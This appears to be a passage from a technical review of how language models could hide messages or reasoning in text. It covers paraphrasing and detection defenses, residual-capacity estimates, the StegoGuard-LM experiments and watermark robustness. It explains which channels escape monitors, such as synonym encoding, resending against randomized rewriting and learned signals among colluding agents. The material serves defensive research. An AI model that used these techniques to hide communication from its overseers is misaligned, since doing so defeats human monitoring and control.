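Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's text. They wanted a paraphraser that an operator could trust because it was too weak to read hidden information and preserve it. A paraphraser as capable as the sender might recognize the hidden message and pass it on, particularly if it is another copy of the same model.

This only makes sense if rewriting a good answer is easier than producing one. Otherwise the weak model would spoil the answer or have to solve the problem itself, and the operator would gain nothing from the strong model. Roger and Greenblatt believed that rewriting is often easier, and tested this on the math questions.

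"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" compared the context-aware paraphrase with four simpler ways of cleaning up GPT-4's answer. One deleted the reasoning and kept only the final choice, and another put the same stock reasoning in front of every choice. In the other two, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote fresh reasoning, either with GPT-4's final answer as a hint or with that answer pasted in at the end. The paraphrase scored higher than all four and kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo. So the weaker model preserved the substance of the stronger model's reasoning, at least as far as the judge could tell. The comparison could not be repeated on AlpacaEval because the two models' scores there were too close together.

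Some trials lacked this gap in ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which ran the watermark schemes, was less capable than the paraphraser, and in some trials GPT-3.5-Turbo was both the sender and the paraphraser.

### From success rate to bits

The trials yield a frequency, $f$, with which the receiver recovers the entire payload. To turn it into a capacity, Roger and Greenblatt treated the channel as one that either delivers all $n$ bits intact or scrambles them completely:

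$$C = n + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2(1-f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

The receiver starts with $n$ bits of uncertainty about the payload. The other terms subtract the uncertainty that remains after decoding. The middle two are negative and account for the receiver not knowing whether this attempt succeeded. The last accounts for the $2^n - 1$ other payloads that could be the true one after a failure.

For a 4-bit payload that arrives intact half the time, $n = 4$ and $f = 0.5$. The two middle terms are each 0.5 × log₂ 0.5, or −0.5, so together they subtract 1 bit. The last term subtracts 0.5 × log₂ 15, or about 1.95 bits, leaving a capacity of about 1.05 bits. The capacity would be roughly 2 bits, half the payload, if the receiver could tell which deliveries had failed. If the receiver only guesses, $f$ is 1/16 and the formula gives zero. For long payloads, the capacity is close to $f$ times $n$.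 A 30-bit payload that arrives intact half the time has a capacity of about 14 bits.

### What got through

Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer without a noticeable drop in quality. Paraphrasing brought nearly all of them below 2 bits per answer. Only two prompted schemes, both with 30-bit payloads, got more than 1 bit through, and they also harmed answer quality the most.

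The figure of three bits per kilobyte depends on answer length. The table gives the average lengths that Roger and Greenblatt measured and the rate that 2 bits per answer works out to at each length.

| | AlpacaEval | AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|
| Length, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,274 bytes | 807 bytes |
| Length, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,310 bytes | 748 bytes |
| Length, GPT-4 | 980 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| 2 bits per answer, converted | 1.5 to 2.0 bits per KB | 1.8 to 2.7 bits per KB |
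| Entropy of an answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 783 bits | 521 bits |

Three bits per kilobyte is thus the least favorable case, rounded up.

The last row of the table shows how much freedom a model has in choosing the content and wording of an answer. Two bits is well under 1% of that. The prompted schemes were meant to hide at most 30 bits in an answer, so this doesn't mean that paraphrasing removed the other 99%. The test didn't measure how much would survive from a scheme that hid several hundred bits.

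The averages also don't show that some answers deliver the whole payload. With a 30-bit payload, a capacity of 2 bits per answer means that about one answer in twelve delivers all 30 bits and the rest deliver nothing. For agents that exchange many messages and can repeat themselves, this is quite different from delivering 2 bits in every answer.

Roger and Greenblatt explain why a crude scheme can get past the paraphraser. Suppose the receiver detects an $n$-bit payload with probability $q$ and the paraphraser detects it equally often, but independently. The payload gets through when the receiver detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, which gives a capacity of about $nq(1-q)$. If both detect a 30-bit payload nine times out of ten, the capacity is still 2.7 bits. In one of their examples, the payload was the made-up name of a town in a story. The paraphraser kept the name when it rewrote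 the story, as it would have kept any name.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second check, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked. This caught the most blatant payloads. But a sender that avoided suspicious-looking answers still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality. In their conclusion, the 3-bit figure depends on both a context-aware paraphraser and a penalty for abnormal answers.

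### What the rewriting cost

On the math questions, paraphrasing lowered the quality scores only slightly compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On AlpacaEval, the scores fell by 8%, even when the answers contained no payload. Roger and Greenblatt took this to mean that only some kinds of text can be paraphrased efficiently. They expected little harm in programming, planning, math, medicine and law, where a strong model's value often lies in insights that survive rewording. They expected more harm in tasks that depend on the exact wording, such as writing poetry or editing for clarity.

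A quality score can also miss changes that matter to another agent. In one sample answer, to a question about drawing a king and a heart from a deck of cards, the sender multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The context-aware paraphrase corrects the product to 1/208, though neither number answers the question. A judge might well prefer the corrected version, but an agent checking the sender's arithmetic would find nothing wrong with that step, and the sender would still treat 1/20 as the number it had reported.

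At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added only 5% to the bill. The delay was more serious. Paraphrasing added 50% to the generation time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the added cost and delay still depend on how much cheaper and faster the paraphraser is than the original model. Delay adds up when agents have to wait for each other's messages.

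### Is three bits an upper limit?

Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives something closer to a lower bound on the information a sender can get through, although the word "prevents" in their summary of the result suggests an upper bound. According to Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the formula gives the smallest amount of information consistent with a given rate of exact recovery, as long as all payloads are equally likely. The true amount can be higher, as with the 100 synonym choices in the first section.

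In the example with 4 bits and a success rate of one half, three of the bits might always arrive while the fourth is random. The receiver would still get the whole payload right half the time and the formula would still give 1.05 bits, but the channel would carry 3. The error is much larger for longer payloads. If 20 bits of a 30-bit payload always arrive and the other ten are random, the receiver recovers the whole payload about once in a thousand attempts. The formula gives about 0.02 bits for this channel, which carries 20.

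Roger and Greenblatt say that their method underestimates capacity, and they checked it against two other estimates on the math questions. One treats each payload bit as a separate channel, which would have revealed the 20 reliable bits in this example. The other counts the wrong bits in each payload. The results did not change much, so partial recovery on that scale probably didn't happen in their trials. None of the three estimates can detect information that remained in the text but that the receiver failed to extract.

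Roger and Greenblatt tried to build the strongest schemes they could, hoping to outdo anything a model might devise by itself, but they may not have succeeded. Their schemes could use long computations, secrets agreed in advance and many hours of human experimentation, which a model may lack. However, a model trained at length by trial and error might exploit irregularities of language that no human designer would think of. The models that Roger and Greenblatt used were also weak by today's standards, so their prompted schemes are poor evidence of what a current model could do with the same instructions.

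Newer results suggest that the figure of three bits per kilobyte doesn't hold in general. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, applied the same formula to a scheme in which Claude Sonnet 4 was prompted to hide 3 bits in the associations of each sentence. The receiver decoded 95.7% of the sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, where guessing would have given 12.5%. Shportko estimates that paraphrasing cut the capacity from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte, which is still several times the 2023 figure.

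The two tests are not directly comparable. In Shportko's test, the sender, receiver and paraphraser all came from the same model family, so the paraphraser was not the weaker model that Roger and Greenblatt recommend. Shportko also didn't score the quality of the text, and the encoding sometimes changed what a sentence conveyed. A stricter judge might have rejected some of those sentences. Even so, the result is a reason to remeasure the residual capacity for each new pair of sender and paraphraser instead of relying on the 2023 figure.

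### Who gets to adapt?

Roger and Greenblatt reasoned that a developer would finish training the main model, freeze its parameters, and only then train a paraphraser against it. A trick that relied on a quirk of one particular paraphraser would soon stop working, so they excluded such tricks. They also excluded messages that try to take control of the paraphraser through instructions.

That assumption is sensible for a frozen model whose text nobody reads until later. But the paraphrasers in the test were ordinary models given a short prompt, and training one to remove hidden information was left for future work. The assumption also fits less well when agents talk to each other for a long time and can see what gets through. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), agents whose messages were rewritten from the start still established communication by the sixtieth round.

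### Is three bits small enough?

Roger and Greenblatt considered encoded reasoning "mostly useless" at 3 bits per kilobyte. This seems right for long and complicated reasoning, especially if an operator splits the text into pieces and paraphrases each one, so that little can accumulate from one piece to the next.

The paper's own demonstration shows, though, that a model sometimes needs very few bits. A choice among 18 opening sentences carries at most 4.2 bits. The hidden result was the year of a presidential election, but the final answer depended only on which party had won, which is a single bit. Two agents that have already agreed on a plan may likewise need only one bit to start it. Small amounts also add up if the receiver can keep them. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of messages can carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text at 8 bits each.

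### Text that resists paraphrasing

Some choices in a text are hard for a paraphraser to undo. Roger and Greenblatt divide these cases into those where the paraphraser cannot write a replacement and those where it cannot tell that a replacement is safe.

Examples belong to the first group. When a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, its choice of example can carry information. Removing that information requires finding another example that works equally well, which a weak paraphraser may be unable to do. Large prime numbers, which some forms of encryption require, are a more extreme case. The paraphraser may detect that a sender could have chosen a prime from a vast number of others to convey information, but still be unable to produce a new one.

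A paraphraser can fail to remove hidden bits from program code because it doesn't understand the code well enough. If two consecutive commands have the same effect in either order, their order can carry a bit. But if the second depends on the first, swapping them breaks the program. Telling these cases apart can require thorough knowledge of the rest of the code, so a cautious paraphraser keeps the original order and leaves the bit in place.

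Roger and Greenblatt suggest making the sender responsible for such choices. A second model could penalize an answer that uses an unusual example where a standard one exists, such as the first in the Wikipedia article on the topic. It could also require primes from a widely used software library and coding standards that leave fewer arbitrary decisions. This canonicalizes content instead of characters, and someone must decide in advance what the standard choice is. There is no standard choice for the retry at noon in the backup report unless the operator sets one.

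These difficulties grow with the gap in capability between the paraphraser and the model whose text it rewrites. The paraphraser has to be weak enough for the operator to trust but strong enough to understand the text. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo could follow GPT-4's solutions to the math questions. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if the best trustworthy model falls far behind the best model in use, paraphrasing may reduce quality too much to be practical. They also tested only one set of instructions and one set of math questions, and expected that code and scientific papers might be harder.

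### When agents work together

The 2023 test judged each answer by itself, but in a conversation between agents, every rewritten message becomes the basis for the next one. Motwani and colleagues point out that if a paraphraser changes the meaning of a message, the agents' histories diverge, because the sender remembers the original and the receiver has read the altered version.

In follow-up experiments in 2024, the same research group tried paraphrasing in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents with different roles write a program together. Performance dropped substantially, even when the paraphraser knew the context. This result is less encouraging than the one for the math questions, and probably more relevant to agents that depend on the details of each other's messages.

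The researchers also estimated how much the agents' messages varied in meaning, and found that they varied little. The researchers think this is because the task was so constrained and the agents already shared conventions for this kind of work. With so few choices of meaning, a paraphraser that removed the choices of wording would leave a sender few ways to hide information. The researchers suspect that agents in free-form conversation have many more choices of meaning.

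## Rewriting every message or only flagged ones: the StegoGuard-LM test

The paraphraser in the 2023 test rewrote every answer, which took time and lowered the quality of some text that hid nothing. An operator might avoid much of this delay and loss of quality by running a detector first and rewriting only the messages it flags. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* describes both approaches in network security, where some active wardens alter all traffic and others wait until a pattern suggests a covert channel.

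In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, published in November 2026, Dimgba and Williams compared rewriting every message with rewriting only flagged ones, using the same language-model responses. Rewriting every response kept the receiver from fully recovering 103 of the 104 payloads hidden in synonym choices. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector set for few false alarms prevented full recovery of one payload.

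### How the test worked

Two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, wrote 160 clean responses. Half were on conversational topics, such as time management for graduate students, and half on technical ones. Dimgba and Williams then tried to hide a payload in each response in three ways:

- *Token-rank encoding* constrains the choice of every token and holds about one bit per token. The responses had about 64 or 256 tokens.
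- *Synonym encoding* replaces a few words and holds one to four bits.
- *Unicode concealment* adds invisible characters that hold eight bits. It served as a control, because a rule can remove the characters.

The StegoGuard-LM test included an altered response only if the receiver could decode it perfectly before any defense was applied. Otherwise, a faulty code could have been mistaken for a successful defense. In 52 responses, no word was suitable for synonym encoding. All three channels worked in 104 responses, and the main results cover the three altered versions and the clean original of each, 416 texts in all. Three quarters of these texts carry a payload, probably a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

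The defense began with a character filter, which cleaned any text containing suspicious invisible characters, regardless of the detector's score. The detector computed that score from 17 measurements. Most of them recorded how probable the wording was under each of two small models and how much the models' predictions differed. For the main results, Dimgba and Williams tested the detector only on topics it had not been trained on.

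The rewriter, Gemma-2-2B, has about two billion parameters. It was instructed to change the wording and sentence structure while keeping the meaning, facts and useful detail. It was smaller than the models whose text it rewrote, which fits Roger and Greenblatt's advice to use a weak paraphraser.

The detector ran at two settings. The cautious one was chosen to flag 1% of clean responses, and the sensitive one to give the best balance between missed payloads and false alarms. Each row of the table gives results for 104 responses.

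| | Treat everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank payloads stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym payloads stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Unicode payloads stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The result in the Unicode row comes from the character filter, which targeted exactly the characters that this channel used. The filter left every payload in the other two channels intact. It deletes only characters in Unicode category Cf, so it would miss variation selectors.

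### Where the detector failed

At the cautious setting, the defense acted on half of the texts with payloads: all of the Unicode texts, about half of the token-rank texts and 1% of the synonym texts. The detector flagged one of 104 synonym texts and one of 104 clean texts, so a synonym payload did not make a rewrite any more likely at this setting.

The scores behind these decisions show the same pattern. Given one text with a token-rank payload and one clean text, the detector scored the altered one higher about 99% of the time. For synonym payloads, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a separate detector on synonym payloads alone raised this only to 74%, so the problem was the weak signal, not the detector's training on other channels.

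Token-rank encoding restricts every word, which makes the text worse. One recorded example contains "calenders" and "schedulING", which a model would be unlikely to write otherwise. A synonym payload, by contrast, may change a single word. In another recorded example, it only replaced "crucial" with "important". Both words are ordinary, and a single word barely affects an average over more than 60 tokens.

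The detector flagged that response, but apparently not because of the payload. Dimgba and Williams trained ten versions of the detector, each with a different topic left out. All ten flagged the response with "important" in it, and nine also flagged the clean original.

Synonym encoding, the channel that escaped detection, also had the smallest payloads. It could carry 2 bits per response, compared with 67 for token-rank encoding. A detector therefore pushes senders toward small payloads, which helps somewhat against a sender with a lot to transmit but does little against two agents that need only a bit or two to start a plan they already share.

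### What selective rewriting saves

If one message in a thousand carries a synonym payload, an operator who rewrote messages at random would rewrite about 1,000 clean ones for every payload stopped. At the rates in the table, rewriting only the messages flagged by the cautious detector would also mean rewriting about 1,000 clean ones per payload, which is no better than choosing at random. With the sensitive detector, the number would be nearly 500. These figures are rough, especially for the cautious setting, where each rate rests on a single flagged text.

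Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate limits how well an intrusion detection system can work. When attacks are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of harmless traffic produces more alarms than all the attacks do.

Rewriting only flagged responses does not save computing time in this design, because one of the detector's 17 measurements compares the response with a paraphrase of it. In live use, the system would have to paraphrase every response before deciding whether to deliver the paraphrase. An operator could drop that measurement with little loss of accuracy, because nearly all of the detector's accuracy came from measuring how probable the wording was.

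The remaining benefit of rewriting only flagged messages is that it leaves clean text alone, which matters more if rewriting does more damage. Dimgba and Williams measured this damage mainly by embedding similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and equals 1 when the texts are identical. In a later part of the experiment, the average similarity after the defense was 0.987 across 48 clean responses, but that average includes 32 responses the defense left unchanged. The 16 it rewrote averaged 0.960, and the lowest score was 0.924.

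Such scores are a poor measure of whether individual facts survive, and the response containing "important" is a better guide. It began by stating that managing time effectively is important for graduate students. The rewritten version began "Juggling coursework, research, and a social life can feel overwhelming," dropped the advice to balance academic work with personal life, and added advice to take breaks. The two versions are about equally good as general tips for students, but rewriting the backup report as freely could lose the number of failed files.

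The example also suggests that rewriting worked so well partly because it was loose. The rewriter removed the word that carried the payload by replacing the whole sentence around it. A more faithful rewriter would have kept the statement that managing time matters, and might have kept "important" too. A rewriter that agents could rely on for exact work might therefore stop fewer than the 103 payloads stopped here.

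Gemma-2-2B both rewrote the responses and scored their quality, and no person rated them. Models may favor their own text, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this even when they score against a fixed list of criteria. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments and attributes about 90% of the measured preference to the evaluators' uncertainty on hard questions. Self-preference matters less here because Gemma did not choose between its own text and someone else's. A more likely problem is that a small model misses the same distinctions when it scores a text as when it rewrites one.

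Another way to limit the drawbacks of rewriting is to choose which steps to apply by how much harm each can do, rather than by how suspicious a message looks. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for agents' outgoing messages that works this way. By default, it removes invisible characters immediately but only logs the changes it would make to visible text. An operator can turn on those changes after seeing how they would affect normal traffic.

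In Metere's test of the filter, with 20 trials per channel, the default setting flagged every synonym payload but delivered all of them intact. With every step switched on, none got through. The flags could have alerted an operator, but flagging alone did not stop the payloads. One of the steps canonicalizes vocabulary, as other rules do characters, by replacing synonyms with a single fixed word, but it only works for synonyms on its list. Metere designed both the test codes and the filter.

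### Deterministic and randomized rewriting

Dimgba and Williams tried both a deterministic rewriter, which always gives the same output for the same input, and a randomized one, whose output varies because it picks among several plausible wordings. They ran the randomized rewriter three times on every text.

Neither deterministic nor randomized rewriting let a complete token-rank payload through. Synonym payloads survived 1 of 104 deterministic rewrites (about 1%) and 10 of 312 randomized ones (about 3%). These counts are too small to rank the two methods, but there is no sign that randomness helped.

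The likely reason is that both versions compose new sentences. A synonym payload is lost once the words that carried it are gone, whatever wording replaces them. Token-rank encoding is even more fragile because the receiver has to follow the text token by token. In the recorded examples, decoding failed at the first token of the rewritten text.

The idea of varying a defense comes from networks, where it did help. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* tested a sender and receiver that could use any of 50 covert channels and kept checking which ones were open. A warden with fixed rules against 95% of the channels delayed them by only about 1%, because they soon found the few it left open. A warden with rules against only 40% of the channels, chosen afresh every two seconds, made the transfer take about 25% longer than the fixed warden did, because a channel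 that had just worked could close at any moment.

That warden gained by changing which channels it blocked. A paraphraser has no such list of rules to vary, since it can change any part of the wording each time it runs. If it tends to preserve something, such as names or sentence order, choosing its words at random doesn't necessarily change that tendency. Randomizing the paraphraser also has no effect on messages the detector fails to flag.

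Randomized rewriting can help a sender that can resend the same text. The 10 surviving payloads came from seven responses, and about half of the randomized rewrites of those seven preserved the payload. Deterministic rewriting gives the same result each time, so resending can't rescue a payload that failed, but a payload that survived once will always survive. Which effect matters more depends on how often the sender can try and how much it learns from each attempt.

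### What exact recovery hides

"Stopped" in these results means the receiver did not recover the whole payload. The defense can easily meet this standard against token-rank encoding, because one wrong bit in a payload of 64 or more is enough to count as stopped.

Dimgba and Williams therefore also examined the fragments that the receiver did decode. After deterministic rewriting, the receiver returned about 7% of the payload on average, and 469 of the 946 bits they could check were correct (49.6%), no better than chance. After randomized rewriting, 1,067 of 1,968 were correct (54.2%). Chance would rarely produce an excess this large if the bits were all independent, but many come from the same text or from repeated rewrites of it, so the excess may still be due to chance. Dimgba and Williams draw no conclusion about leakage from it.

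A different receiver might also have done better. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text contained a hidden message separately from whether a receiver could recover it. They had models hide short messages in 7,200 texts, without any rewriting, and used a program to check whether each message was present. In 168 cases the program could reconstruct the message but the receiving model could not. Given the same 158 texts, one model recovered 157 messages, another 19 and a third only one. A defense tested only against the weakest of these models would appear to block nearly every message even if it had no effect.

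Exact recovery can also overstate how well the receiving model reads the code. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed by one character. The model still returned the original message for 44 of them, apparently because it was guessing a likely word instead of reading the code exactly. A payload of random bits avoids this problem because it offers no likely word to guess.

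Metere uses a measure that can register partial leaks, the *mutual information* between the bits the sender hid and the bits the receiver recovered:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $X$ is a hidden bit, $Y$ is the recovered one, and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. If the two bits are independent, their entropies add up to that of the pair, and the result is zero. If they always agree and 0 and 1 are equally common, all three entropies are 1 bit, and so is the result. A receiver that gets 90% of the bits right would score about 0.53, like the synonym channel in the first section. Small samples inflate the estimate, so Metere applies a standard correction.

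Mutual information still depends on the tester's choice of receiver, so it would not have revealed the 168 messages that were in the text but missed by the receiving model. To claim that rewriting has removed a payload, a tester needs either the strongest receiver available or a direct check of the rewritten text.

### Senders that adapt

A second experiment in *STEGOGUARD-LM* gave senders four rounds instead of a single attempt and told them after each round whether the whole payload had arrived. For each response, Dimgba and Williams prepared up to ten versions encoded by token rank and up to ten encoded with synonyms, and the sender could choose only among these. The defense used the sensitive detector setting. The experiment covered 48 responses, half starting with the token-rank channel and half with the synonym channel.

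Dimgba and Williams compared three kinds of sender. The table gives the bits recovered across all 48 responses, counting only payloads that arrived complete.

| What the sender does after a failure | First round | Fourth round, deterministic rewriting | Fourth round, randomized rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same text | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tries another version in the same channel | 10 | 12 | 12 |
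| Switches to the other channel | 10 | 19 | 20 |

Every complete payload used synonym encoding. The whole gain from switching appeared in the second round and follows almost directly from the test's setup. All 24 senders that began with token-rank encoding failed and switched to synonyms. About a quarter of them then succeeded, the same share as among senders that began with synonyms. A sender that already knew which channel the detector missed would have used it from the start and gained nothing by switching.

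The gain also comes from only a few responses. Switching did better than repeating for six responses with deterministic rewriting and seven with randomized rewriting, and made no difference for the rest. Taken alone, the comparison for deterministic rewriting has a p-value of about 0.03, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But Dimgba and Williams made 27 such comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.13 for both kinds of rewriting, above their threshold of 0.05.

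The experiment is a weak test of adaptation. The senders could not invent anything, and for 28 of the 48 responses they had only one synonym version to choose from. The detector also had an advantage it would lack in practice, because nine of its ten versions had trained on the responses the senders started from. The senders and defenders were small models by late-2026 standards. A current model could devise new codes or identify what the rewriter tends to preserve, though a current rewriter might also preserve meaning more accurately than Gemma-2-2B.

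Studies in which the senders could learn are less favorable to rewriting. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2025), which Dimgba and Williams cite, reports that signals models learned through training or repeated feedback could survive paraphrasing. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting disrupted a signal two agents had already established, but did not stop a signal from forming when messages were rewritten from the start.

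This difference in timing affects how an operator should test a rewriter. Applying the rewriter to finished messages, as most of *STEGOGUARD-LM* does, measures how well it breaks a code that developed without it. Agents behind a permanent rewriter get feedback only on codes that have passed through it. A test of that setup has to let the agents interact with the rewriter in place, then measure what the receiver can recover.

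## Watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing and translation

The hidden codes in the StegoGuard-LM test had little protection against rewriting. Watermarks, which let a detector recognize a model's output, are a harder test of rewriting as a defense. Developers add them openly, and researchers have spent years trying to make them survive paraphrasing because people often reword what a model writes. Their results show which signals are hardest to remove from a text. The watermarked model corresponds to the sender, the detector to the receiver, and whoever rewrites the text to the warden.

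Watermarks are an imperfect parallel to covert channels. Most watermark detectors only test whether a long text contains a known pattern, while the receiver in a covert channel often has to read a payload it doesn't know in advance, sometimes from a short message.

### Marking tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced KGW, the scheme on which much later work builds. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the software takes four steps:

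1. It uses the previous token and a secret key to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" part, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" part.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores.

The bias affects the output only when several next tokens are plausible. After "Barack", the next token will almost certainly be "Obama", whether or not it is green. Text with few plausible alternatives, such as a routine line of code, can therefore carry only a weak watermark.

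A detector with the key repeats the division for every token and counts the green ones. The z-score measures how far that count, $G$, exceeds what chance would produce in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. In one test with γ at one half, texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, where chance would give 100. Here the denominator is √50, about 7.07, so z is 59.5 / 7.07, or 8.4. The detector recognized 98.4% of the texts.

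Now suppose that a paraphraser replaces 40% of the tokens, scattered at random. A token still counts as evidence only if the token before it has survived too, because that one determined which tokens were green. Both survive with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which leaves 72 of the 200 tokens. About 57 of those are green, as before. The other 128 are green half the time, which adds 64, for a total of about 121:

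$$z \approx \frac{121.4 - 100}{7.07} \approx 3.0$$

The text now scores below the threshold, but part of the mark remains. Only about one unmarked text in 800 would score this high by chance. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long would score about 6 after the same treatment. A paraphraser that hides the mark in each message may therefore leave it easy to detect in a day's messages taken together.

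The result depends on where the changes fall. If the paraphraser replaced one continuous block of 80 tokens, almost 60% of the evidence would survive and z would be about 5. Scattered changes do more damage when the division depends on more of the preceding text, as in the variants that *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. If the division depended on all of the last four tokens, scattered changes would leave only about 8% of the evidence.

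Light editing does not remove a strong watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 green tokens. An editor who knows the key and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves 600 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 6.3.

### Marking sentences by their meaning

*SemStamp* (2023) watermarks sentences instead of tokens. An encoder turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The scheme divides the space of possible embeddings into regions and uses the preceding sentence to decide which regions are valid for the next one. The model generates candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region. The detector counts the sentences in valid regions and computes a z-score, much as KGW does with tokens.

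Changing "finished" to "completed" barely changes a sentence's embedding, so the mark usually survives. *SemStamp* strengthens this effect by training the encoder to give a sentence and its paraphrase similar embeddings. According to *SimMark* (2025), a successor called k-SemStamp divides the embedding space into regions around clusters of similar sentences instead of dividing it at random. SimMark itself encodes the mark in the similarity between consecutive sentences.

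These schemes rely on the paraphraser keeping the sentences intact and in order. When it splits one sentence into two, the next sentence has a new predecessor, so the detector checks it against the wrong regions. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *AliMark* that most paraphrases by GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences. On summaries of book chapters, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

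AliMark instead gives each sentence eight bits of a fixed secret sequence. Its detector tries joining and splitting sentences, then looks for the best match with the sequence. It recognized 67% of the summaries after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase.

*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on sentence order by using the same regions for every sentence of a text. It also favors sentences far from the border of a region, because a small change in meaning is less likely to push them across.

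They compared SAMark with earlier schemes, including Google's SynthID, which marks tokens, and PMark, which marks sentences according to their position in the text. The texts had up to 12 sentences, or up to 256 tokens for the token-level schemes. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them in three ways: a simple paraphrase, a strict one that had to avoid the original words and phrases, and a translation into Chinese and back. The table gives the percentage of marked book summaries that each detector recognized at a 1% false-alarm rate.

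| Scheme | What it marks | No rewriting | Simple paraphrase | Strict paraphrase | Chinese and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | tokens | 100.0 | 64.0 | 34.4 | 54.4 |
| SynthID | tokens | 99.8 | 23.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| SemStamp | sentences | 96.0 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 58.6 |
| k-SemStamp | sentences | 98.6 | 61.7 | 43.1 | 65.9 |
| PMark | sentences | 98.0 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| SAMark | sentences | 98.0 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

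Paraphrasing that avoided the original words nearly halved the detection rate for KGW but hardly affected SAMark's. On ordinary web text, SAMark's detection rate was somewhat lower, at 77% after the strict paraphrase. Its lowest rate across both kinds of text and both models that wrote them was 73%.

Such percentages depend heavily on the setup. Li, Qu and colleagues also tested KGW on book summaries with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but used a much smaller model to write them and GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them. Their detector found the watermark in none of the paraphrased texts. A warden can't conclude from one result that its own paraphraser will remove watermarks as well.

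A low detection rate doesn't prove that a mark has disappeared, either. After the strict paraphrase, the KGW detector recognized only 34% of the summaries in the table, but it still scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one about 90% of the time. Two colluding agents may accept a much less reliable signal than a university, which can't tolerate many false alarms if it accuses students on the basis of a watermark.

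### One bit or a whole payload

Watermarks that carry a payload, such as a user's account number, do far worse. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) tested seven schemes that put 32 bits into 250 to 350 tokens. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the texts, the detectors read between 49.8% and 50.9% of the bits correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Even when software deleted or replaced only 10% of the words, the detectors recovered almost no payloads in full. The schemes ran at settings that barely affect text quality, and stronger watermarks might have lasted better.

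If errors are independent, an accuracy of 50.9% leaves a capacity of less than 0.01 bits per text, so a sender would need more than a hundred texts to deliver one bit.

A weaker paraphraser leaves more of the watermark's message readable. In *MirrorMark* (2026), which tested 36 bits in 400 tokens, detectors read 51% to 62% of the bits correctly, depending on the scheme, after a paraphrase by Pegasus, an older model that rewrites one sentence at a time. The best result corresponds to about 1.6 bits of information per text. That scheme uses an error-correcting code, yet it scored 50.1% against GPT-5-mini in the test by Gloaguen and colleagues. *StealthInk* (2025), which used 24 bits in 300 tokens, also found a marked drop in accuracy and calls paraphrasing a major challenge for watermarks of this kind.

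The z-score shows why a mark can be detectable even when its payload can't be read reliably. In the example above, 200 tokens gave a score of 3.0 after the paraphrase. If 32 bits had to share those tokens, each bit would have about six, and its score would be 3.0 divided by √32, or about 0.5. The receiver would read each bit correctly about 70% of the time, but would read all 32 correctly in only about one text in 75,000. The text would still have a residual capacity of about 4 bits, which a test of exact recovery would miss. GPT-5-mini evidently destroyed much more of the evidence than this example assumes.

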